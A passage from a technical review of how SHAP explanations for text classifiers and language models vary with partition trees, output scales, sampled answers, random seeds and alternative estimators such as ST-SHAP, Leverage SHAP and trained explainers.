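| 8 runs | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With 6 runs, SHAP can split the phrase with "film" absent or with "film" present, but not both. It therefore divides half of the phrase's credit correctly and shares the other half equally among its words. All three sets of scores add up to 0.3, and each would be the same on every rerun. Two people with different budgets could each confirm that their own explanation is repeatable and still disagree about whether "bad" should be red.

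The two entries for "not bad" are tied in the queue because the phrase has the same effect with and without "film". SHAP breaks the tie at random. Either order gives the same scores here, but the order would matter if two different phrases had exactly the same effect and the budget covered only one of them. Such ties should be rare with a neural network's outputs, and the perfect agreement in the detector study suggests that they made no difference there.

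In the older copy, the batch size, which is the number of altered texts that SHAP runs together, can change the scores for the same text and tree if the budget runs out. SHAP takes a whole batch of entries from the queue before it adds any of the new halves, so a large batch includes groups with small effects that a small batch would have left for later.

### Two trees for "not very good"

A larger budget removes the effect of stopping early, but the scores still depend on the tree. Suppose an output rises by 1 only when all three words of "not very good" are present. If the words are added one at a time, the last one gets all the credit. Each word comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

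A tree rules out some of these orders. If two words form a group, they have to arrive one straight after the other.

| Order of arrival | Word that gets the credit | Allowed with "not very" as a group | Allowed with "very good" as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | good | yes | yes |
| very, not, good | good | yes | no |
| good, not, very | very | yes | no |
| good, very, not | not | yes | yes |
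| not, good, very | very | no | yes |
| very, good, not | not | no | yes |

The scores of "not", "very" and "good" are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when "not very" is a group, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when "very good" is a group. Both sets of scores are exact for their tree. The most strongly coloured word changes from "good" to "not", although the text, the classifier, the replacement and all eight outputs are the same.

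The effect can be much larger in a deep tree. If the output for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." rose by 1 only when all eleven tokens were present, each token would get 1/11, or about 0.09, without groups. In the tree from the log, the credit halves at every split. The exclamation mark and the full stop are separated out after two splits and get 0.25 each, while "have" and "no" are separated out after five and get about 0.03 each.

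This is an extreme case, because no real classifier depends equally on every token. At the other extreme, a model that adds up an effect for each word gives the same scores with any tree, as described in SHAP's documentation for linear models. Most text classifiers fall between the two. The more an output depends on combinations of words, the more the tree can affect SHAP's scores.

Users may not realise that SHAP's default settings group words using a tree. SHAP builds a new tree for every text from the tokens of the classifier's own tokenizer. Two classifiers that split a word differently can therefore have different trees for the same sentence, even if their outputs depend on its words in the same way.

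### Owen values and Winter values

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen described how to divide earnings among players who belong to groups. An Owen value is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the members of each group arrive together. The grouped scores for "not very good" are Owen values. In 1989, Eyal Winter extended the rule to groups within groups, such as towns within regions within countries.

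SHAP's documentation describes the results of Partition SHAP as Owen values. In his master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Fulop (2024) argues that they are instead Winter values, because the method uses a tree with many levels, and that they cover only the special case of a tree that always splits in two. In SHAP's code repository, he proposed a way to calculate Owen and Winter values for user-defined groups.

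Owen and Winter values divide an effect differently when it needs all four words of "not a very good". If "not a very" is a single group of three, the Owen values give 1/2 of the effect to "good" and 1/6 to each of the other words. If "not a" is also a group within that group, the Winter values still give 1/2 to "good", but 1/4 to "very" and 1/8 each to "not" and "a". Partition SHAP would calculate Winter values from such a tree.

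The dispute is over the name and doesn't change any scores. SHAP's *Exact explainer* uses "Owen values" to mean Shapley values applied repeatedly to nested groups, which is what Winter values are. The project has since partly adopted Fulop's term. It merged his proposal in June 2025, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels the output of Partition SHAP "Binary Winter values". The name still matters to anyone looking up the formula, because the standard definition of Owen values has only one level of groups and would give different numbers for most texts.

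SHAP's *Partition explainer* states that the library's exact, permutation and partition methods all give the same answer with an unlimited budget. This is true only if all three use the same tree. The exact and permutation methods can work with or without a tree, and without one the exact method gives ordinary Shapley values. For "not very good", those values would be 1/3 for each word, while Partition SHAP would give either 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, however many runs it had.

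Fulop checked part of this claim on a table of Californian house prices with eight features. His program, given the same tree, reproduced the scores of both the exact and the partition methods. For most of the 100 predictions he compared, the grouped scores were also close to ordinary Shapley values. This is encouraging, but eight features are an easy test, and a model's output for a sentence with a negation may depend much more on combinations of words. Fulop also wrote that he knew of no earlier study of how Partition SHAP behaves, although it was already the default for text and images.

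### When grouping helps

If a text mentions New York, ordinary Shapley values also use copies of the text that contain only "New" or only "York", and the classifier's output for those copies affects the credit for the whole name. If the tree joins the two words, the total for "New York" depends only on copies that contain both or neither. SHAP's documentation presents this as a main advantage of the method for closely related features. Captum's users get a similar benefit when they treat "Palm Coast" as one feature.

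Grouping also changes how much credit goes to features that can replace each other. In Fulop's example, a model needs one feature together with either of two interchangeable ones. Ordinary Shapley values are 2/3 for the necessary feature and 1/6 for each of the other two. With the interchangeable features in a group, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Fulop considers the grouped scores more faithful because the model needs two things and each gets half the credit. However, the ungrouped scores better reflect that removing the necessary feature always destroys the effect, while removing only one of the others changes nothing.

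Fulop also tested grouping on a model built to deceive explanation methods, using a table of criminal records. The model based its predictions on race, but switched to other features when the input looked like one of the unnatural copies that explanation methods create. Kernel SHAP gave high scores to several other features, which hid the bias. Partition SHAP revealed the importance of race, but also gave high scores to some irrelevant features. It may have revealed race because hiding related features together makes the copies more natural. Fulop warns that success against one kind of attack doesn't guarantee success against others.

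These benefits require a tree that joins the right words. The default text tree joins only neighbours, so it can group "New York" but can't pair "not" with "good" when they are at opposite ends of a sentence. According to SHAP's notebook, leaving credit with an unsplit group is reasonable in text because a continuous stretch of words is a sensible unit. For tables, the notebook recommends other methods because sharing credit between columns can be undesirable. The reasoning for text holds if readers see a score for the whole phrase, but not if they see an equal share for each word and mistake it for a separate finding about that word.

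### The detectors under other tests

Schoenegger and colleagues recognised that a fixed tree guarantees perfect agreement between reruns, so they added tests that don't depend on repetition. In one test, a language model replaced one random token of each text with a new word or phrase. They kept only edits that left the classifier's decision unchanged, and compared the scores of the unedited words before and after the edit.

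| Classifier | SHAP | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 0.896 | 0.478 | 0.367 |
| Solaiman | 0.812 | 0.439 | 0.135 |
| DetectGPT | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.129 |

The two classifiers with perfectly repeatable SHAP explanations are Guo and Solaiman, named after the researchers who built them. For these two, SHAP was also the steadiest method when the text changed slightly, though its agreement was no longer perfect. The edit may have changed both the tree and the classifier's reaction to the other words, and the experiment can't separate these effects. For DetectGPT, agreement was about as low after an edit as between two runs on an unedited text, so the classifier's own randomness probably hid any effect of the edit.

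In another test, Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT into new documents to check whether SHAP's highest-scored word was in a plausible place. They expected the top word to come from a ChatGPT sentence if the classifier labelled the document machine-written, and from a person's sentence if it labelled the document human-written. This happened in 81% of documents for Guo and 63% for Solaiman, against 64% and 48% for random scores. A miss isn't necessarily SHAP's error, because a classifier can mistake a person's sentence for ChatGPT's. But for Solaiman, the top word came from the wrong kind of sentence in 37% of documents, even though a rerun would have highlighted the same word.

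The researchers also asked 36 students to predict the classifiers' decisions before and after seeing explanations of similar texts. Among the third or so who saw SHAP explanations, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

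## Output scale and random generation when a language model is explained

SHAP also requires a single number from every model run, and the user has to choose which one. A classifier's prediction can be expressed as a probability, a log-probability or log-odds. If a language model answers in sentences, the user first has to choose how to score the text.

### Three scales for "not bad film"

The first section gave scores for "not bad film" in probabilities and log-odds. The table adds log-probabilities and shows where the differences come from. The probability of a positive verdict is 0.5 with neither "not" nor "bad", 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.8 with both.

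| Scale | Effect of "bad" before "not" | Effect of "bad" after "not" | Score of "bad" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | +1.79 | −0.20 | +1.59 |
| Log-probability | −1.61 | +0.69 | −0.46 | +0.93 |

Log-odds magnify differences in probability near 0 and 1, so the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 becomes larger than the rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Log-probabilities magnify only differences near 0, so the fall exceeds the rise by even more. SHAP therefore colours "bad" 13% as strongly as "not" in log-odds and 49% as strongly in log-probabilities.

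The order of "not" and "bad" stays the same because no other word affects the output. With three words that matter, a change of scale can reverse the order of two of them. Take an invented review, "clever, moving story". The gap between the scores of "clever" and "moving" is

$$\phi_{\text{clever}} - \phi_{\text{moving}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{clever}) - v(\text{moving})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{clever story}) - v(\text{moving story})\bigr]$$

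Suppose the probabilities of a positive verdict are 0.60 for "clever", 0.50 for "moving", 0.95 for "clever story" and 0.99 for "moving story". In probabilities, the SHAP value of "clever" is 0.03 higher than that of "moving". In log-odds, the value of "moving" is 0.62 higher, mainly because the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is large on that scale.

The choice between log-odds and probabilities affects confident classifiers most. In the debugging log's example, "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", DistilBERT's probability of "positive" was 0.9998 with or without the second half. In log-odds, the first half scored +10.47 and the second half −1.00. In probabilities, the scores are +0.81 and −0.14, so the second half would look almost twice as strong relative to the first.

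### Turning a written answer into a number

Suppose a language model answers a question about a document, and the user wants to know which parts of the document led to the answer. One option is to calculate how likely the model is to write the original answer after each altered prompt. The other is to let the model write a new answer each time and measure how similar it is to the original.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced MExGen, which can do either. Its likelihood score is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. For an original answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens and an altered prompt $x_S$, it is

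$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_S)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ are the answer's tokens before token $t$. Using the sum instead of the average would multiply every score by $\ell$ and leave the colours unchanged. Using the probability of the whole answer, however, can hide differences between sentences. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 12%. Suppose hiding one sentence of the document lowers the probability per token to 0.5, and hiding another lowers it to 0.1. The probability of the whole answer is then practically zero in both cases, so the two sentences seem equally important. The average log-probability, by contrast, falls by 0.59 for the first sentence and 2.20 for the second.

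*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) treats each prompt token as a voter that supports possible answers. If adding a token makes an answer less likely, the method counts that change as zero. Applied to the answer "positive" for "not bad film", this rule gives +0.35 to "not" and +0.20 to "bad", compared with ordinary scores of +0.30 and 0. "Bad" is now clearly red because it lowers the output by 0.4 in half the orders, and those falls no longer count against it.

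*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares new answers with the original by the words they contain, giving rare words more weight. By this measure, "It is safe" and "It is not safe" are quite similar. The published algorithm also departs from the Shapley formula by giving every coalition the same weight when it subtracts the average similarity without a token from the average with it. For prompts of four or more tokens, it can therefore rank the tokens differently from the Shapley formula, even if the software runs every coalition.

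Similarity scores can also give credit to words that have little to do with the question. In an illustration of MExGen, a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born. It answers that she "was born and raised in Houston". With "and raised" removed from the biography, the model answers that she was born in Houston, which is just as correct, but the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The words "and raised" therefore get credit even though they affect only the phrasing of the answer.

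### How much the choice changes the ranking

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the likelihood score with five similarity measures on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They used C-LIME, a variant of LIME, to explain DistilBART's summaries of the articles. To explain Flan-T5-Large's answers to the questions, they used L-SHAP, a variant of SHAP that hides only a few neighbouring parts of the text at a time. The table shows the average rank correlation between scores based on each similarity measure and scores based on likelihood.

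| Similarity measure | Summaries, C-LIME | Questions, L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore: matches the tokens of both answers by their meaning in context | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Embeddings: compares one list of numbers for each whole answer | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Entailment: estimates whether one answer follows from the other | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM: modelled on the SHAP library's method for text-only models | 0.46 | 0.47 |
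| BARTScore: uses another model's probability of the original answer, given the new one | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The similarity measures agreed much better with each other, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 for the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 for the questions. L-SHAP tries every coalition it allows, so random sampling of coalitions cannot explain the low correlations in the right-hand column. Two Kernel SHAP runs with 2,000 samples had a correlation of 0.52 on MNLI. Likelihood and similarity disagree by roughly as much, but more samples would not remove that disagreement.

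To find out which output score works best, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the parts of the input ranked as most important and measured how much the output changed. Measuring that change also requires an output score, and the explanations that used the same score as the test generally did best. Likelihood did well whichever score the test used, so they recommend it when the model's probabilities are available.

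In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on BERTScore better showed how the model had produced a summary, and 35% chose those based on likelihood. The participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlighting, so they could judge whether an explanation looked plausible but not whether it accurately described the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues caution that the survey measures perception.

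### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. The same altered prompt can therefore produce different answers, and the similarity score changes with them. Scores based on the likelihood of a fixed answer avoid this, because the software reads the probabilities directly without generating a new answer.

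"Not bad film" shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a language model labels the text with one word, scored as 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and writes "positive" with the same probabilities as before. The software draws one answer for each of the eight coalitions.

The scores still average +0.3 for "not" and 0 for the other words over many such explanations. In a single explanation, the typical error is 0.32 for "not" and 0.33 for "film", a word that has no effect on the model. "Not" ranks above "film" in only 56% of explanations, ties with it in 35%, and ranks below it in 9%. None of this variation comes from coalition sampling, because the software includes every coalition.

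Drawing 100 answers for each coalition and averaging them reduces the typical error to about 0.03, but requires 800 model runs for three words. TokenSHAP also chooses coalitions at random. Horovicz and Goldshmidt attribute the differences between runs to that choice and say that scores "may slightly vary". Repeating the explanation with the same coalitions would show how much variation comes from the answers alone.

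*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how random answers affect the properties of Shapley values. The scores normally add up to the correct total because the output for every coalition between the empty and the full text is both added and subtracted, so it cancels out. If the software generates a new answer each time it needs a coalition's output, the added and subtracted outputs may differ and fail to cancel. For the text "not bad", for example, the model might rate "not" alone as "positive" when the software calculates the score for "not", and as "negative" when it calculates the score for "bad". If "positive" counts as 1 and "negative" as 0, the total would then be 0.5 too high.

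Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it restores the correct total. With ten features, it also cuts the number of model runs from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model seem less random than it is. If the user deletes the stored answers and starts again, the new scores will also have a correct total but may highlight different words. Storing the average of many answers for each coalition would keep the total correct and make the scores steadier.

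### Evidence from repeated explanations

Naudot and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to repeating an explanation. They gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms, asked it for the most likely disease and scored each new answer by its similarity to the original. They then compared the scores from stored answers with the scores from freshly generated ones. Both sets of scores cover every coalition, so they differ only because of the answers the model happened to generate.

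At a temperature of 0.2, the stored-answer scores stayed close to the others more consistently than scores from two methods that use less computation by skipping most coalitions. This is mildly reassuring, but 0.2 is low, and the experiment covers one model and one type of prompt. Naudot and colleagues also measured agreement by cosine similarity, which, like Pearson's correlation, can stay high even when the top feature changes.

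Work from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include the more direct test of explaining one fixed prompt many times and reporting how many top words the explanations share. The size of the effect for current models is therefore unknown, but it probably depends on the temperature and on how freely the model can phrase its answer.

### What deterministic decoding changes

At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding, and Enouen and colleagues use it in all their experiments. It removes randomness from the answers, but it also changes the target when the software scores the written text.

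In the labelling example, a greedy model answers "negative" for "not" alone and for "bad" alone, and "positive" for both together. With neither word, the two labels are equally likely. If the model writes "negative" in that case, "not" and "bad" each score +0.5. If it writes "positive", both score 0. Averaging over sampled answers gave +0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Greedy decoding gives repeatable scores here, but they are the same whether the model's chosen label has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

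A language model may not give the same output every time, even at a temperature of 0. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports a test in which 12 language models judged the same material five times at that setting. For the least consistent combination of model and prompt, the runs agreed 95.54% of the time. That rate is high for a single verdict, but an explanation with ten features can use 1,024 answers. If only 1% of them changed, about ten answers would differ between two explanations.

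### Models that hide their probabilities

Many commercial language models return only text, so likelihood scores can't be computed for them. Even if a model returns the probabilities of its few most likely tokens, these may not be enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that altering the prompt can make the original answer very unlikely. If the part of the biography that mentions Houston is missing, "Houston" may drop off the list, and the software has no probability to use.

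For a short answer, the user can estimate the probability by asking the model many times and counting how often that answer appears, as in the labelling example. A long answer rarely recurs word for word, so the user needs a similarity measure instead. For the summaries, BERTScore came closest to the likelihood scores, but the correlation was only 0.58, so the two could still highlight quite different words.

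Monteiro Paes and colleagues concluded from the code of the SHAP library's summarisation example that it gives the new answer to a second model and uses that model's log-odds for the original answer. The highlighting then depends partly on a model that the user never meant to explain, so replacing that model could change the highlighting.

Another option is to ask the model to write down a probability. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* did this with loan data, a table rather than ordinary text, and used SHAP to explain the number each model wrote. The method works with any model that follows the instruction, but the written number may not match the probability with which the model would choose that answer. Rounding can also hide small effects. If a model writes 0.85 whenever its estimate lies between 0.83 and 0.87, a word that moves the estimate within that range appears to have no effect.

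## Methods that make repeated runs agree

Researchers have proposed several ways to make repeated SHAP runs agree. Some make each run more accurate, while others only make every run give the same answer. A standard formula shows the difference by splitting an estimate's average squared error into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}\hat\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{spread between runs}}+\underbrace{\lVert\mathbb{E}\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{systematic error}}$$

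Here $\phi$ stands for the exact scores, $\hat\phi$ for the scores from one run, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many runs. *Improving KernelSHAP* measured both parts of the error over 250 runs for one person in a census dataset. Almost all of Kernel SHAP's error came from variation between runs.

Better sampling brings the runs closer to the exact SHAP scores as well as to each other. Switching off the randomness also makes the runs agree, but they can all still have the same error.

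### Fixing the seed

The simplest remedy is to set the random seed to a fixed number, so that the software draws the same samples every time. This takes no extra computation and helps people reproduce a result or debug a program, but it does not make the result more accurate. With ten random orderings of "not bad film", about 17% of seeds wrongly rank "bad" above "not", and anyone who fixes one of those seeds will get the wrong ranking in every run.

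A fixed seed can also hide the fact that someone chose it for its result. Someone who tries ten seeds on "not bad film" has an 85% chance of finding at least one that ranks "bad" first, and can then publish that seed with the explanation. Others will reproduce the result exactly but won't know how many seeds the person tried. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) mentions this kind of seed hacking as a risk of unstable sampling. Running the explanation with a few other seeds would expose it.

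### Using complete layers of coalitions

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of the randomness in Kernel SHAP. Their example uses tabular data, with a model that identifies varieties of dry beans from 16 features. When they explained the same bean three times with identical settings, the three lists of the four most important features differed.

The reported Jaccard coefficient for 20 explanations with a budget of 200 is 0.74, where 1 means that every run chose the same features. The formula divides the number of features chosen in every run by the number chosen in at least one. With four features per run, the result is either 1 or at most 0.6, so the 0.74 may be an average over pairs of runs.

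Kelodjou and colleagues sort the coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with one feature in place or one missing, layer 2 those with two in place or two missing, and so on. Kernel SHAP starts by running every coalition in the lowest layers. It then switches to random draws from all the remaining layers, sometimes while it still has enough budget to complete the next one. Their alternative, ST-SHAP, keeps completing layers for as long as it can and draws at random only within the next layer. For 15 features and a budget of 1,200, the two methods spend their runs like this:

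| Layer | Coalitions | Kernel SHAP | ST-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | all | all |
| 2 | 210 | all | all |
| 3 | 910 | some of 960 random draws | all |
| 4 | 2,730 | some of the same 960 | 50 random draws |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | some of the same 960 | none |

ST-SHAP draws no coalitions at random when the budget is exactly 30, 240 or 1,150. In the bean example, layer 1 uses 32 of the 200 runs, and Kernel SHAP draws the other 168 at random from more than 65,000 coalitions.

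Kelodjou and colleagues tested ST-SHAP on eight tabular datasets, generating 20 explanations for each of ten rows per dataset. Whenever the budget exactly filled the layers, all 20 explanations of a row included the same features. In further tests on several of the datasets, ST-SHAP's scores were generally about as close to the exact scores as Kernel SHAP's were at the same budget.

### What complete layers leave out

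A Shapley value averages a word's effect over all 100 positions at which it can arrive in a 100-word text, but layer 1 covers only the first and the last. ST-SHAP averages the effects at those two positions and then adds the same amount to every word's score so that the total is correct:

$$\phi_j=\tilde\phi_j+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\phi_i\Bigr)$$

where

$$\tilde\phi_j=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{j\})-v(\emptyset)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\bigr]$$

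Averaging a word's effect when it is added first and when it is added last gives its exact SHAP score if words interact only in pairs, as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad film". The average effect of "not" then changes at a steady rate from the first position to the last, so the average of those two effects equals the average over all positions. This method gives wrong scores when three or more words act together.

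Suppose a model's output for "not a very good film" rises by 1 only when "not", "very" and "good" are all present. Each of these words has an effect of 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added last, so each gets 0.5 before the correction. The scores add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from each of the five words. This leaves "not", "very" and "good" with 0.4 each, and "a" and "film" with −0.1 each. The exact scores are 1/3 for the first three words and 0 for the other two. "A" and "film" would be faintly blue in every run, although they don't affect the output.

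Kelodjou and colleagues used $R^2$ to compare the layer 1 scores with exact scores on five of the tables. $R^2$ is 1 when the two sets of scores match and 0 when the layer 1 scores are no better than giving every feature the same score.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | Random forest | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Movie | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
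| Adult (incomes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Dry Bean | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Credit Card (defaults) | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These are averages, and a few bad cases can pull them down. For the support vector machine on Dry Bean, the median was 0.51, still far from a match. The Credit Card figures come from only ten rows. The order of the features agreed more closely than the sizes of their scores. Even in the worst case, the random forest on Credit Card, the two rankings put about 82% of all pairs of features in the same order.

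The paper also checks how well the fitted scores reproduce the model's outputs, but only on the coalitions used for the fit. A good result doesn't show that the scores would reproduce the outputs for coalitions that ST-SHAP left out.

Layer 1 is quick to compute because it needs only two model runs per feature. For the support vector machine on Dry Bean, it took 0.03 seconds, while the exact calculation took 7.4 seconds. But a 100-word review needs 200 runs for layer 1 and another 9,900 to complete layer 2. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for BERT, the two layers together would take about two and a half minutes.

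### Running each coalition with its opposite

The SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP already runs the model on each sampled coalition of words and on the coalition of all the other words. *Improving KernelSHAP* proposed this paired sampling, which is still random but makes the estimates more accurate.

"Not bad film" shows why it helps. Kernel SHAP earlier drew "not" alone and "bad" alone, and gave "film" a score of +0.8 although the classifier ignores it. Now add the two opposites, "bad film" and "not film":

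| Coalition | Output | Opposite | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.4 | "bad film" | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | "not film" | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Once the total is fixed, the regression depends only on these differences. In the first row, the score of "not" minus the scores of "bad" and "film" must equal 0.3. All three scores must also add up to 0.3, so "not" gets 0.3. By the same reasoning, the second row gives "bad" a score of 0, which leaves 0 for "film". All three scores are exact after four sampled coalitions.

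The same thing happens in a text of any length if words interact only two at a time, because each difference then fits the exact scores perfectly. The software needs only enough different pairs to determine all the scores. If three or more words act together, some random error remains, and its size depends on the classifier.

Tests on tabular data suggest that pairing helps a lot. In Musco and Witter's experiments with decision-tree models, pairing cut the squared error to about a quarter or less for every number of samples they tried. Without pairing, the same reduction would take about four times as many samples. *Shapley Values* proves that pairing helps Kernel SHAP.

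### Drawing every size of coalition equally often

Musco and Witter also changed how often Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of each size. They used leverage scores, a statistical measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. For SHAP's regression, the leverage score of a coalition $S$ turns out to be very simple:

$$\ell_S=\binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

A coalition's leverage score is one divided by the number of coalitions of that size, so drawing coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores makes every size equally likely. For a 100-word text and a budget of 200, Leverage SHAP runs the model on the full text, the empty text and two coalitions of every size from 1 to 99. Only four of these coalitions keep only one word or leave out only one, whereas Kernel SHAP would typically use about 39 of its 200 samples on such coalitions. Leverage SHAP then corrects for the changed probabilities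 by giving the sampled coalitions different weights in the regression. It also pairs each sampled coalition with the one that contains all the other words.

Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP on eight tables of data, running each method 100 times for each number of samples they tested. They used tree models because software can calculate exact Shapley values for these quickly, even with many features. On average, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of Kernel SHAP. On the four tables with the most features, which are the closest to text in size, its squared error was about 65% of Kernel SHAP's. Kernel SHAP could match that on those tables with about one and a half times as many samples.

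When Musco and Witter added a lot of random noise to the model's outputs, the advantage of better coalition sampling shrank or disappeared on several tables. Such sampling may therefore help little when a language model writes a different answer each time.

They also prove a limit on the error. With a budget that grows roughly in proportion to $n\log n$, the scores satisfy, with high probability,

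$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The user can make $\epsilon$ smaller by using more samples, but $\gamma$ depends on the model and the input. $\gamma$ measures how badly a simple sum of feature scores reproduces the model's outputs, so it is higher when features interact strongly. On four tables with at most 16 features, $\gamma$ was below 1 in at least three-quarters of cases. It could be higher for BERT, which would weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also limits only the total squared error of the scores, so two words with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks.

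### Choosing background rows that represent the data

Compress-then-explain addresses the variation that comes from drawing a small background at random. Baniecki and colleagues first compress the dataset with kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small set of real rows so that each function in a broad family of smooth functions has nearly the same average over those rows as over the full dataset. SHAP then uses these rows as its background. They prove that the error in each coalition's output is at most a constant times a measure of how much the small set differs from the full dataset.

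The researchers tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets, repeating each experiment 33 times. They treated the scores from the full validation set as correct. On Give Me Some Credit, Kernel SHAP's average error was 39% lower than with the same number of random rows, and its standard deviation across repeats was half as large. A user would need about 2.7 times as many random rows to reduce the error as much, based on the square-root rule for background rows. The paper's estimate is similar, at two to three times. Picking 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, so the added time is negligible.

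Compress-then-explain reduces both the spread between runs and the error, provided that the full dataset is the right comparison. But it may not identify the top-ranked features more accurately. In Hwang and colleagues' test with a decision tree, compressed backgrounds missed the full background's top three features more often than random backgrounds did. However, Baniecki and colleagues found improvements for XGBoost models, so the method doesn't fail for all tree models.

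For text, compression matters only when SHAP uses background documents. Baniecki and colleagues compressed a set of 25,000 film reviews by selecting 128 of them, using 768 numbers from DistilBERT to represent each review. The selection took about 5 to 10 seconds. They used reviews selected this way to improve a variant of LIME, but tested SHAP only on tabular data.

### Training a model to predict the scores

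Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict a review's SHAP scores in one pass, without running the classifier on altered copies of the review. The trained model has no random step when it explains a text, so it always gives the same text the same scores.

It learned from scores that Yang and colleagues had calculated in advance with 25 random orderings per text. They explained 25,000 Yelp reviews and took 9,815 MNLI explanations from a public collection. They set aside a tenth of the texts for testing. The table shows the rank correlation of several methods with the 25-ordering reference scores.

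| Method | Yelp | MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33.4 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123.3 |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 |
| 25 orderings with another seed | 0.84 | 0.75 | 183.7 |

On Yelp, the explainer came closer to the reference scores than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples, in less than a hundredth of the time. On MNLI, which had far fewer training examples, it beat Kernel SHAP only at the smaller sample counts. Yang and colleagues also adapted FastSHAP, an earlier method that learns from the classifier's outputs instead of finished scores. Memory limits allowed only 32 altered copies per text, and FastSHAP reached just 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI after three days of training.

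In another test, Yang and colleagues hid the highest-scored words and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. By this measure, the explainer did better than Kernel SHAP run with 200 samples but worse than Kernel SHAP run with 2,000.

Most of the computing time comes before the first explanation. At the reported speed, calculating scores for 25,000 Yelp reviews would take one A100 about 53 days. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good results, and scoring those would take 10 to 11 days. Even then, the explainer would have to explain about 27,500 reviews before it saved any time over Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples. The method suits a company that explains every review on its site, but not someone with one disputed text.

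### Mistakes that the explainer repeats

The explainer's errors are the same in every run. Yang and colleagues suggest that it can miss important words that are rare in the training data. If a reviewer calls a meal "insipid" and the classifier relies on that word, the explainer might give it a low score every time, and repeating the explanation would not reveal the mistake. The explainer also scores a text without running the classifier on it, so if a developer updates the classifier, the highlighting stays the same until someone trains a new explainer. Its design also doesn't guarantee that the scores add up to the correct total.

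Training an explainer brings back some randomness, because the result depends on the random seed. Explainers trained on the full data with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.76 with each other on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. With a tenth of the data, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.45. Two companies that train their own explainers for the same classifier could therefore highlight different words in the same text, although each would get the same highlights each time it reran its own explainer.

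A user can correct some of the explainer's mistakes by adding a few sampled orderings to its prediction. On Yelp, adding two orderings raised the correlation with the reference scores from 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orderings alone. With five orderings, the correlation was 0.71 with the explainer and 0.69 without it, so the explainer contributed little. Because the orderings are sampled, the result also depends on the seed again.

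### Reporting the uncertainty

Interval methods report how far each score might be from its exact value, without changing the score. *Improving KernelSHAP* estimates the variance of the scores from the samples as they come in. This variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the software can forecast how many more it needs and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Estimating the variance takes no extra model runs, but reaching a narrow interval may take many.

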